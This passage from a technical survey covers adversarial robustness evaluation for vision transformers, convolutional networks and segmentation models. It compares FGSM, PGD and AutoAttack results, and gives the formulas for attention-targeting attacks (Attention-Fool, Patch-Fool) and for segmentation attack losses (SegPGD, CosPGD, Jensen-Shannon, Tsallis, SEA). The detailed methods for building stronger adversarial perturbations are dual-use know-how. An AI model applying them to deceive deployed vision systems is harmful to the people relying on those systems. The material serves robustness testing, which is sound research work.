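| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The accuracies under attack are percentages of 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Nonzero values are therefore higher than robust accuracy over all test images, and zeros are the same. For ViT-L/16 on ImageNet, the 27.9% accuracy under FGSM corresponds to about 23% of all images.

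FGSM is a poor measure of robustness here. It made the largest BiT model look far more robust than any ViT on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it reduced the same architecture to 1.2% accuracy. ViT-L/16's 1.2% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 isn't evidence of robustness either, because APGD fooled the model on the remaining images. PGD started from the original image and took 20 steps of $\varepsilon/20$, so it too could reach the edge of the ball only by never changing direction.

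Mahmood and colleagues concluded that ViTs provide no extra security against a white-box attacker. That holds for the perturbation budgets they tested, but a test in which every model scores zero can't show whether some models would be more robust than others at 1/255.

### Transfer between the two families

Perturbations computed on a ViT often fail on a ResNet, and vice versa. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this using PGD perturbations of up to 1/255 on models trained on JFT-300M. Perturbations computed on a ViT lowered a ResNet's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points, and those computed on a ResNet lowered a ViT's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

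Mahmood and colleagues measured more transfer at a perturbation size of about 16/255. Using images that both models had classified correctly, they tried FGSM, PGD and iterative FGSM with momentum, and kept the highest error rate. On ImageNet, perturbations made for ViT-L/16 fooled a small BiT model 34.3% of the time, and those made for the BiT model fooled the ViT 11.8% of the time. In both studies, perturbations transferred more often from the transformer to the convolutional network than in the other direction.

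The larger budget probably explains much of the difference in scale. Low transfer between models helps against an attacker who has to use a substitute model, but much less against one who has the model's weights. Mahmood and colleagues combined a ViT and a BiT model into one defence and attacked it with a weighted blend of the two models' gradients. The attack left an average robust accuracy of 47.5% on CIFAR-10 when it weighted the gradients equally, and 26% after they tuned the weighting.

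### Comparison under matched training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared models that differed in size and training. This criticism only partly applies to Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who tested a wide range of sizes and grouped models by training data. But they took their pretrained ViTs from one earlier paper and their pretrained ResNets from another, so the training methods may still have differed.

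Bai and colleagues chose two models of similar size: DeiT-S, a ViT with about 22 million parameters that can be trained well without extra data, and ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. DeiT-S reached 76.8% accuracy on clean images and ResNet-50 reached 76.9%. The training still differed, because DeiT-S used a different optimiser and stronger data augmentation, which alters or mixes training images.

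Under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, about a quarter of one 8-bit level, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255 both fell to zero.

Bai and colleagues then trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 adversarially at 4/255 with a one-step attack. With its usual augmentation, DeiT-S failed to learn and kept only about 4% accuracy under five steps of PGD. Gradually strengthening the augmentation over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. ResNet-50 trained without trouble but was less robust until they replaced its usual activation function, ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape that transformers use.

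| Model | Activation | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The choice of activation function accounts for the whole robustness gap between the original ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues also found that training DeiT-S with the ResNet's optimiser and lighter augmentation lowered its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD by 8.4 points, to 31.9%.

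The results of the three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. At perturbation sizes of 1/255 or below, normally trained ViTs had a modest advantage over convolutional networks in several comparisons, though it varied with the training data and the attack. At 4/255 and above, normally trained models of both kinds failed completely, so the advantage has little practical value. Among adversarially trained models, changing one component of the ResNet removed the difference in robustness. These results don't support a general claim that attention makes a classifier robust to PGD.

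Bai and colleagues found that transformers classified images unlike the training data, such as blurred or stylised pictures, more accurately than CNNs, and they attributed this to self-attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) attributes part of the advantage to other features of transformer design. These findings don't apply to PGD resistance, because PGD searches for the most damaging change to an image instead of applying a typical one.

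### Adversarially trained transformers

Debenedetti and colleagues questioned the standard way of training transformers because Bai and colleagues had trouble with augmentation. They found that adding strong augmentation to adversarial training reduced both clean and robust accuracy. Ordinary ViTs need strong augmentation to avoid overfitting, but adversarial training already makes every image harder.

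They worked mainly with XCiT, a transformer variant whose attention operates between the features of the tokens instead of between the tokens themselves. Small convolutions then pass information between neighbouring patches. On ImageNet at 4/255, the standard training method gave XCiT-S12 a robust accuracy of 28.70% under AutoAttack. They changed three things in turn:

- Raising ε gradually over the first ten epochs brought robust accuracy to 29.36%.
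- Using only cropping, flipping and slight colour changes as augmentation brought it to 38.78%.
- Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.05 to 0.5 brought it to 41.78%.

Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 71.68% to 72.34%. For DeiT-S, the new method gave 37.90%, compared with the 35.50% Bai and colleagues reached by gradually increasing the augmentation.

The table compares models at 4/255. The ResNet-50 is the GELU version from Bai and colleagues, and the others use the method of Debenedetti and colleagues.

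| Model | Type | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, GELU | Convolutional | 25 million | 67.38% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 22 million | 66.80% | 37.90% |
| XCiT-S12 | Transformer | 26 million | 72.34% | 41.78% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 29 million | 71.64% | 44.44% |
| XCiT-M12 | Transformer | 46 million | 74.04% | 45.24% |
| XCiT-L12 | Transformer | 104 million | 73.76% | 47.60% |

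ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. With the new training method, it was more robust than either transformer of similar size, and it also led XCiT-S12 under an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, by 41.44% to 39.94%. With the standard method it hadn't learned at all, so a comparison using only that method would have ranked these architectures quite differently.

XCiT-L12 ranked first on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard in 2022, with 47.60% robust accuracy. RobustBench has added more models since then, so this figure is not a current record. The robust model also had lower clean accuracy than the same architecture trained normally for 100 epochs, which reached 82.65%.

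Accuracy under AutoAttack was much lower at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Models trained for that budget scored between 25.00% (XCiT-S12) and 28.74% (XCiT-L12), compared with 17.14% for a GELU ResNet-50 and 19.72% for a ReLU version from another group. One-step training at this budget caused label leaking, so Debenedetti and colleagues switched to two steps.

Pre-training was important on small datasets. An XCiT-S12 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 from scratch kept 39.49% accuracy at 8/255, while one first trained adversarially on ImageNet kept 56.14%.

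### Five steps or a hundred

Debenedetti and colleagues also varied the number of PGD steps from 5 to 100, setting the step size to 1.5ε divided by the number of steps. The budget was almost certainly 4/255, although the caption to these results gives it as 8/255. The clean accuracies are those of the models trained for 4/255, and the accuracies under attack are far above the 25% to 29% measured under AutoAttack for models trained for 8/255. Elsewhere in the paper, XCiT-M12 has 51.50% accuracy under ten steps of PGD on a subset of the images, very close to the 51.71% in these results.

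| Model | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 49.16% | 48.91% | 48.71% | 48.69% | 41.78% |
| XCiT-M12 | 51.96% | 51.71% | 51.55% | 51.53% | 45.24% |
| XCiT-L12 | 53.75% | 53.52% | 53.37% | 53.36% | 47.60% |

Twenty times as many steps lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Judging by this alone, an experimenter might conclude that PGD had found nearly everything there was to find. AutoAttack, however, left accuracy six to seven points lower. (The PGD figures cover all 50,000 validation images and the AutoAttack figures a subset of 5,000, but sampling error is too small to explain the gap.)

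The choice of attack can change which model looks more robust. Debenedetti and colleagues first trained XCiT-L12 with a one-step attack. Its robust accuracy was higher than XCiT-M12's under ten steps of PGD (52.22% to 51.50%), but lower under APGD with cross-entropy (46.14% to 47.58%) and under the full AutoAttack (43.78% to 45.24%). The larger model, XCiT-L12, overcame this deficit only after they retrained it with two attack steps.

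They also checked for gradient masking. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell steadily as ε rose and was near zero by 16/255. On 2,345 images that had survived both versions of APGD, FAB succeeded once and the gradient-free Square Attack never did. On each image they examined, 20 PGD runs from different starting points reached very similar losses. These results suggest that the gradients were not masked, though the attacks have many components in common.

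To explain the success of XCiT and ConvNeXt, Debenedetti and colleagues measured how close a short attack came to a long one. If $L_k$ is the loss after $k$ steps and $L_{200}$ the loss after 200, their measure is

$$d_k = \frac{L_k - L_{200}}{L_{200}}$$

A value near zero means that $k$ steps did almost as well as 200. Throughout training, short attacks came closer to matching 200 steps on XCiT and ConvNeXt than on ResNet-50. They were also much more effective on an XCiT trained with the new method than with the standard one. This fits the idea that these models became more robust because they were trained against stronger attacks, but the measurements don't show which caused the other.

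### Losses that act on attention

All the attacks above raise a loss computed from the model's final output. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, argue that such attacks mostly ignore one of a transformer's weaknesses. An attention head computes $S = A(X)\,X W_V$, where the rows of $X$ are the tokens, $A(X)$ is the matrix of attention weights, and $W_V$ produces the values. By the product rule, a small change $dX$ alters the output by

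$$dS = \underbrace{dA \; X W_V}_{\text{through the weights}} + \underbrace{A \; dX \, W_V}_{\text{through the values}}$$

An attacker can change the content that tokens pass on (the values) or how much weight each token gets (the attention weights). Lovisotto and colleagues compared the gradients through these two routes in the first six layers of several transformers. In ViTs and DeiTs, the median gradient through the attention weights was about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. PGD therefore mainly follows the gradient through the values, almost as if the attention weights were constant. The measurement used a single image, and a median can hide a few large entries, so the result is better evidence of a tendency than of its exact size.

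The softmax causes the imbalance. Suppose a query's scores with two keys are 7 and 0, and the attacker controls the second key. The softmax gives that key a weight of 0.0009, and raising its score from 0 to 1 increases the weight only to 0.0025. The gradient is tiny here, so it does little to guide an attack on the final loss toward higher scores, even though the weight would reach 0.5 at a score of 7 and 0.95 at 10.

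Attention-Fool, the attack that Lovisotto and colleagues propose, avoids the flat stretch by raising the scores directly, before the softmax. Let $B^{hl}_{ji}$ be the score between query $j$ and key $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and let $i^*$ be the key that the attacker controls. The loss for one head is the average score of that key over all $n$ queries, and a smooth version of the maximum combines the heads and layers:

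$$L^{hl}_{kq} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} B^{hl}_{ji^*}, \qquad L_{kq} = \log \sum_{l} \exp\Big(\log \sum_{h} \exp L^{hl}_{kq}\Big)$$

The smooth maximum concentrates the attack on the heads where it is working best, whereas a plain average might favour small changes across all heads. Lovisotto and colleagues also rescale the queries and keys in each head so that heads with large vectors don't dominate. A second version of the loss, $L_{kq^*}$, counts only the query of the class token, whose final representation the classifier uses to predict the label. The attacker adds either loss to the cross-entropy and runs standard PGD. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) adapts this combination to segmentation models.

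Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) developed a related attack, *Patch-Fool*. It selects the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, summed over all tokens and heads, then changes that patch to raise both the cross-entropy and the attention the patch receives in each layer. Its loss uses the attention weights after the softmax, so in the example above its gradient would be almost as small as that of the cross-entropy.

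Lovisotto and colleagues used a simplified attention layer with random inputs to find conditions that make attention weights easy to redirect. The attack needed a smaller change when the query and key maps had large weights, the vectors were long, or the average input was far from zero. In the last case, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, so moving a single key towards the queries makes it the best match for nearly all of them. Trained transformers appear to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, the largest factor by which the combined query and key maps can stretch a vector rose from 0.80 at random initialisation to 60.96 after training.

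### Patches instead of small changes

Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool mostly replace a small square of the image. Inside the square the attacker may choose any valid colour, and outside it nothing may change. In the Attention-Fool experiments, the square is one 16 × 16 patch, $p$, with the constraint

$$p \in [0,1]^{3 \times 16 \times 16}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \|p - 0.5\|_\infty \le 0.5$$

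PGD needs almost no adjustment for a patch attack, because the constraint is still an ℓ∞ ball, centred on mid-grey instead of on the original patch. But the limit is very different from the usual ε-ball. In a 224 × 224 image, the patch contains 768 of the 150,528 colour values, or 0.5%. A patch attack may set these to any value, whereas an attack at 4/255 may change every value in the image by up to 4/255. Neither set of permitted images contains the other, and the patch is plainly visible. *CaptionFool* (2026) classes Patch-Fool with sparse attacks, which limit the number of pixels that change instead of the size of each change.

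Fu and colleagues also provide two stricter versions. Sparse Patch-Fool limits the number of altered pixels inside the patch, and Mild Patch-Fool adds an ℓ∞ limit. The example limit is 0.1, or about 25/255, which is still larger than the usual budgets for a whole image.

Lovisotto and colleagues put their patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images and ran 250 steps of PGD. For models with 384 × 384 inputs, the patch covers only 0.17% of the image. The table shows robust accuracy for undefended models.

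| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ViT-B, 384 | DeiT-B | DeiT-B, 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 55.1% | 13.5% | 31.2% | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| Cross-entropy and $L_{kq^*}$ | – | 2.6% | 13.0% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| Cross-entropy, momentum | 49.0% | 3.1% | 13.2% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| Cross-entropy and $L_{kq^*}$, momentum | – | 0.1% | 1.9% | 13.1% | 40.6% |
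| Patch-Fool loss, momentum | – | 17.5% | 47.8% | 52.9% | 68.2% |

The attention loss strengthened the attack on all four transformers in the table, but by very different amounts, with the largest gains on the ViTs. On the DeiTs, adding momentum helped far more, and the version of the loss that counts all queries weakened the attack on DeiT-B, raising the model's accuracy from 16.8% to 19.3%. Much of plain PGD's weakness was therefore due to its update rule rather than the lack of an attention loss.

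The Patch-Fool loss did worse than cross-entropy alone with the same momentum, which supports the argument against using weights after the softmax. To compare the losses alone, Lovisotto and colleagues left out Patch-Fool's choice of patch and replaced its optimiser, so the result doesn't measure the strength of the complete attack.

A gradient-free patch attack left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy, far more than any of the gradient attacks did. The usual test for gradient masking is whether a gradient-free attack beats a white-box one. Cross-entropy PGD would therefore have passed, even though it failed on a tenth of the images that the attention loss could break.

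ResNet-50 was the most robust model in these tests when each attack included momentum. Bai and colleagues had reported the opposite for a different attack, which places up to four textured patches over as much as 10% of the image. Under that attack, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. They traced the gap to augmentation. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised its accuracy to 49.1%. Patch position also matters, and Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a patch in the centre could harm a convolutional network more than one in the corner.

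*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2022) reports that ViTs handled natural corruption of individual patches, such as noise, better than ResNets did, but were more vulnerable to patches optimised by an attacker. The paper attributes both results to attention, which can reduce a damaged patch's influence or, under attack, spread that influence to every other token.

A patch can affect predictions well beyond the area it covers. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer, with a 64 × 64 patch covering less than 0.64% of the image. On one version of DETR, a patch optimized to increase cross-entropy lowered the detection score (mean average precision) from 54.4 to 31.8. A patch optimized only to raise attention scores in the first transformer layer lowered it to 2.1, even though the researchers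 excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch.

When an attack makes small changes to the whole image, an attention loss can add little against undefended transformers, because ordinary APGD already reduces their accuracy to zero at the usual perturbation budgets. It could help more against adversarially trained transformers, which keep over 40% accuracy under AutoAttack. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack all rely on the model's output. The patch experiments did not test this possibility, because they used only undefended models.

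## Attacks on segmentation models

A segmentation attack has to make the model mislabel hundreds of thousands of pixels with a single change to the image. The simplest method uses PGD to maximize the model's training loss, the cross-entropy averaged over all pixels. This attack is weak, and most newer attacks keep PGD but replace the average with a loss that weights the pixels differently.

### Why average cross-entropy is a weak attack loss

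PGD follows the gradient of the total loss, which adds up a contribution from each of the $N = HW$ pixels:

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \sum_{k} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_{k,i}} \, \nabla_x z_{k,i}$$

The factor $\nabla_x z_{k,i}$ describes how the image affects the logit of class $k$ at pixel $i$. The other factor depends only on the loss and determines how much the pixel influences the attack. For cross-entropy, it equals $p_k$ for each wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the true class. The Euclidean norm of the vector of these values lies between $1 - p_y$ and $\sqrt{2}(1 - p_y)$, so it grows as the probability of the true class falls. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) derive similar bounds and conclude that the pixels the model already gets most wrong have the greatest influence.

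Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.99 at one pixel, which it classifies correctly, and 0.01 at another, which it misclassifies. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits have lengths of 0.014 and 1.40, so the misclassified pixel has 99 times the influence of the correct one. The summed loss can also increase more when no label changes than when a new error appears. Lowering the misclassified pixel's true-class probability from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the loss by 2.30 and changes no label, while lowering the correct pixel's from 0.99 to 0.45 creates a new error but raises the loss by only 0.79.

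A classifier assigns one label to each image, so the attacker can stop once that label is wrong. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so the attacker has to keep changing the image to fool the remaining pixels, while the pixels that are already wrong still contribute to the gradient. Gu and colleagues found that wrong pixels supplied most of the loss during an attack on an adversarially trained PSPNet, a convolutional segmentation model.

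### The early view that segmentation models resist attack

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, used FGSM and its iterative version with this average loss. They reported that ordinary segmentation models had some inherent robustness, and that adversarial examples often stopped working when the image was rescaled or otherwise transformed. Other early work found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks. Many researchers concluded that segmentation models were inherently harder to attack than classifiers, a belief that Matyasko and colleagues now call mistaken.

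Running the attack for longer removed much of the apparent robustness, even without a new loss. Matyasko and colleagues ran 300 iterations with average cross-entropy on an undefended Cityscapes PSPNet and reduced its mIoU to 1.0% at 1/255. This is not a controlled comparison, because the models differ from those of 2017, but the result shows that segmentation models are not robust in general, even to attacks that use average cross-entropy.

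Attacks needed more steps to defeat adversarially trained models. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet on Cityscapes with three-step PGD and attacked it at 8/255. Its mIoU was 28.8% after 10 steps of PGD, 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100. A tester who stopped at 10 steps would have reported about seven times the mIoU measured after 100. An earlier paper by the same group also showed that adversarial examples for segmentation can transfer between models.

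### SegPGD

Gu and colleagues split the average loss into a part from the correct pixels, $P^T$, and a part from the wrong ones, $P^F$, and gave each part its own weight:

$$L = \frac{1 - \lambda}{HW} \sum_{i \in P^T} L_i + \frac{\lambda}{HW} \sum_{i \in P^F} L_i, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t - 1}{2T}$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. The part a pixel belongs to depends on the model's current prediction, so it can change at every step. With $T = 10$, the weights change as follows.

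| Step | Weight on correct pixels | Weight on wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The first step gives no weight to misclassified pixels, and the last weights them almost the same as correctly classified ones. Ordinary PGD is equivalent to keeping $\lambda = 0.5$ at every step, because multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't change the sign of the gradient.

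If the attack kept $\lambda$ at zero, it would ignore misclassified pixels, and later changes to the image might make some of them classified correctly again. Dense Adversary Generation, the older attack that adds up gradient steps, has this weakness because it uses only the pixels that are still classified correctly. Gu and colleagues tried fixed values of $\lambda$, and these also did worse than the linear schedule. Logarithmic and exponential schedules worked about as well as the linear one, so the gradual change seems to matter more than its exact form.

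The SegPGD paper also argues mathematically that SegPGD gets more pixels wrong than PGD in the same number of steps. The argument is strongest for the first step, where it assumes that pixels the model gets wrong on the clean image will stay wrong after a small change. For later steps it relies only on the larger weight SegPGD gives to correctly classified pixels, so the evidence that SegPGD converges faster is mainly experimental. In the experiments, SegPGD lowered mIoU more than PGD did in the same number of steps, on both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

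The weights reduce the imbalance without removing it. In the two-pixel example, the wrong pixel still has 33 times the influence of the correct one at step 6, and 81 times at step 10.

### CosPGD

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, criticise SegPGD for treating a pixel as simply right or wrong. A pixel with a true-class probability of 0.51 and one with 0.99 get the same weight, and a tiny change that moves the first to 0.49 changes its weight suddenly. They replace the two weights with a continuous one, the cosine similarity between the model's probabilities at a pixel and the true label, written as a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

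$$L = \sum_i \cos(p_i, e_{y_i}) \, L_i, \qquad \cos(p_i, e_{y_i}) = \frac{p_{i,y_i}}{\|p_i\|_2}$$

A correctly classified pixel with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the first class is the true one, gets a weight of 0.88, while a misclassified pixel with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.12. No schedule is necessary because misclassified pixels keep a small weight, which grows again if their predictions move back towards the true class. For a targeted attack, the weight is one minus the cosine, so the pixels whose predictions are furthest from the target get the most weight. The method also works for tasks where predictions aren't simply right or wrong, such as optical flow, which estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames.

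Agnihotri and colleagues tracked the gradient over 100 iterations on DeepLabV3, another convolutional model. The gradient's sign changed less often under CosPGD than under PGD or SegPGD, which suggests that less of the movement cancelled out. After 100 iterations at 8/255 on Pascal VOC, the model's mIoU was 6.79% with PGD, 2.69% with SegPGD and almost zero with CosPGD. However, Gu and colleagues had run 100 steps of PGD at the same budget on their own undefended DeepLabV3 and measured 2.85%, so the choice of trained model can matter as much as the difference between PGD and SegPGD here.

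*CosPGD* illustrates a typical way for an attack to stall. In one image, PGD and SegPGD changed most of the predicted labels to a class that was already present, so the region that belonged to that class stayed correctly labelled. CosPGD changed the label there too. A very short attack can also rank models wrongly. PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three iterations of SegPGD, but less robust from five iterations on. With CosPGD, DeepLabV3 already looked more robust after three iterations.

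### Jensen-Shannon divergence and masked cross-entropy

Croce and colleagues tackled the imbalance with two different losses. The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When one of them is a label with all its probability on the true class, the formula depends only on $p = p_y$ and simplifies to

$$L_{\text{JS}} = \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p)\log(1 + p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, p \log p$$

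This loss is zero when the model is certain of the true class and approaches its maximum of $\log 2$, about 0.69, as $p$ falls to zero. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so a few badly misclassified pixels can dominate its average. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $\tfrac{1}{2}\, p \log(1 + 1/p)$. This factor approaches zero as $p$ does, so badly misclassified pixels have little influence on the gradient.

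This property would hinder a targeted attack on a classifier, because an image far from the target label would supply almost no gradient. But in an untargeted segmentation attack, it directs the search towards pixels that are still classified correctly or are close to being so.

The second loss, masked cross-entropy, drops wrong pixels altogether:

$$L_{\text{MCE}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k z_k = y\big] \cdot (-\log p_y)$$

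The bracket equals 1 for a correct pixel and 0 for a wrong one. This is SegPGD with $\lambda = 0$ at every step, so it has the same risk of letting wrong pixels become correct again. The mask also makes the loss jump whenever a pixel switches between correct and wrong, which would disrupt Auto-PGD (APGD) because it uses the loss to set its step size. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient.

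They expected masked cross-entropy to work better with a large ε and the Jensen-Shannon loss with a small one. With a large ε, the attack can push misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they are unlikely to become correct again, so the loss can ignore them. With a small ε, many of these pixels stay near the boundary, so the loss still has to include them. The results mostly fit this expectation. On an adversarially trained Pascal VOC model, the Jensen-Shannon loss reduced pixel accuracy to 88.7% at 4/255 and masked cross-entropy reduced it to 89.2%, while at 12/255 they reduced it to 38.6% and 31.5%, respectively.

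### The Tsallis loss

Matyasko and colleagues use a family of losses in which a single number, $q$, controls how confident a pixel must be to attract the attack:

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1 - p^{1-q}}{1 - q}, \qquad \frac{dL_q}{dp} = -p^{-q} = p^{1-q} \cdot \left(-\frac{1}{p}\right)$$

The last bracket is the derivative of cross-entropy, so the Tsallis loss scales each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by $p^{1-q}$. As $q$ approaches 1, this factor approaches 1 and the loss becomes cross-entropy. At $q = 0$, the loss is $1 - p$, the total probability the model gives to the wrong classes. For any $q$ below 1, a confidently misclassified pixel has little influence on the gradient, and a lower $q$ reduces that influence further.

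To find where the gradient is largest, Matyasko and colleagues combine this factor with the lower bound on the cross-entropy gradient. The result is proportional to $p^{1-q}(1 - p)$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\frac{1 - q}{p} = \frac{1}{1 - p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p^* = \frac{1 - q}{2 - q}$$

The peak is at 0.75 for $q = -2$, at 0.5 for $q = 0$ and at 0 for $q = 1$. These positions are exact for two classes but only a guide for more, because the bound is then not tight.

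TsallisPGD starts at $q = -2$ and raises $q$ in equal steps to 1, which moves the peak from pixels classified correctly with fair confidence to the most badly misclassified ones. Halfway through, $q$ is −0.5 and the peak is at a correct-class probability of 0.6. Matyasko and colleagues chose this range from six candidates on a separate validation set and used it in all their main tests. Like SegPGD, the attack ends with a loss close to ordinary cross-entropy.

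The next table applies the formulas to four pixels in a two-class model. The model is wrong about the pixels with true-class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.45, and right about the other two. Each row shows how the influence on the attack divides among them. (For CosPGD, the calculation treats the cosine weight as constant within a step.)

| Loss | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 49.5% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 0.5% |
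| SegPGD, step 6 of 10 | 33.9% | 18.8% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| CosPGD | 1.4% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 7.6% | 48.4% | 42.8% | 1.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Tsallis, $q = 0$ | 1.9% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 1.9% |
| Tsallis, $q = -2$ | 0.0% | 37.2% | 55.6% | 7.2% |

All the alternatives reduce the influence of the confident error, but most of that influence shifts to pixels near the boundary. The confident correct pixel gets little in every row because the softmax is almost flat there, and only a low $q$ gives it a noticeable share. In a real image, the totals also depend on the number of pixels of each kind, and early in an attack most pixels are usually confident and correct.

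### The Semantic Ensemble Attack

Since different losses work best on different models and budgets, Croce and colleagues combined three of them in the Semantic Ensemble Attack (SEA), a counterpart to AutoAttack for segmentation. SEA makes a separate run of 300 iterations with each loss: Jensen-Shannon, masked cross-entropy, and a balanced version of masked cross-entropy designed to lower mIoU.

An attack can't easily target mIoU directly, because the score depends on counts from the whole test set. Croce and colleagues use an upper bound instead. Leaving the false positives out of the denominator of the IoU can only raise the score, so for a class $s$ with $N_s$ pixels in total,

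$$\text{IoU}_s \le \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

The right-hand side is the model's accuracy on that class. Averaging over classes gives a bound in which each correct pixel counts for $1/N_s$, and the attacker can lower this bound one image at a time. The balanced loss divides each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the number of pixels of its class in the training images. If the training set has 100 times as many road pixels as bicycle pixels, one bicycle pixel has the same weight as 100 road pixels.

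All three runs use APGD with a shrinking perturbation budget. In early tests, the attack sometimes got stuck regardless of the loss, although a larger ε could always bring accuracy down to zero. SEA therefore spends the first 90 iterations at 2ε, the next 90 at 1.5ε and the last 120 at ε. It projects the image onto the smaller ball at each change, so the final image stays within the ε limit. For the same number of iterations, this schedule nearly always beat both a single run at constant ε and three shorter runs from different starting points, with the largest gains at ε = 12/255.

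SEA then picks the worst result for each image. For pixel accuracy, it keeps whichever of the three attacked images has the fewest correctly classified pixels. It can't combine errors from different attacks on the same image, because an attacker can submit only one version of it.

For mIoU, swapping one image changes the counts for the whole test set, so there are too many combinations to try them all. SEA uses a greedy search:

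1. Start with the attack that gives the lowest mIoU when used on every image.
2. Go through the images in random order. For each one, switch to another attack's version if that lowers the mIoU of the whole set.
3. Repeat until a full round brings no improvement, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds.

The search may miss a slightly worse combination. It can also pick different images from those that minimise accuracy, so SEA's two scores for a model may come from different sets of attacked images.

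The table compares SEA with the two earlier attacks. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU. UPerNet is a segmentation decoder, used here with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. Segmenter uses a small vision transformer, ViT-S.

| Model and budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, UPerNet, undefended, 0.5/255 | 46.9% / 24.0% | 43.0% / 18.6% | 31.1% / 8.6% |
| VOC, UPerNet, adversarially trained, 4/255 | 89.0% / 65.6% | 88.7% / 64.8% | 88.6% / 64.9% |
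| VOC, UPerNet, adversarially trained, 12/255 | 56.6% / 26.4% | 45.3% / 15.8% | 28.1% / 5.5% |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 41.7% / 9.7% | 38.5% / 8.6% | 33.3% / 5.4% |

The third row shows the largest differences, with accuracy under SEA 17.2 points lower than under SegPGD and 28.5 points lower than under CosPGD. At 4/255, the same model is equally robust to all three attacks, perhaps because few further errors are possible within that budget. SEA also reduced the accuracy of a published model, whose training was partly adversarial, to 0.2% at 2/255.

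Better losses account for only part of these gaps. SEA uses 900 iterations where the others use 300, and Croce and colleagues ran SegPGD and CosPGD with ordinary PGD at a constant ε. When Matyasko and colleagues ran both attacks with APGD and the shrinking budget, the accuracy of the model in the third row fell from 45.3% to 35.9% under SegPGD and from 56.6% to 34.6% under CosPGD. The optimiser therefore accounts for more than half of SegPGD's shortfall and more than three-quarters of CosPGD's. The change also made CosPGD the stronger of the two attacks on this model.

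SEA consists only of gradient attacks, and Croce and colleagues warn that it may overestimate the robustness of models with masked gradients. More iterations would probably not make it much stronger against adversarially trained models, since increasing them from 300 to 500 per run lowered the scores by about 0.1 points.

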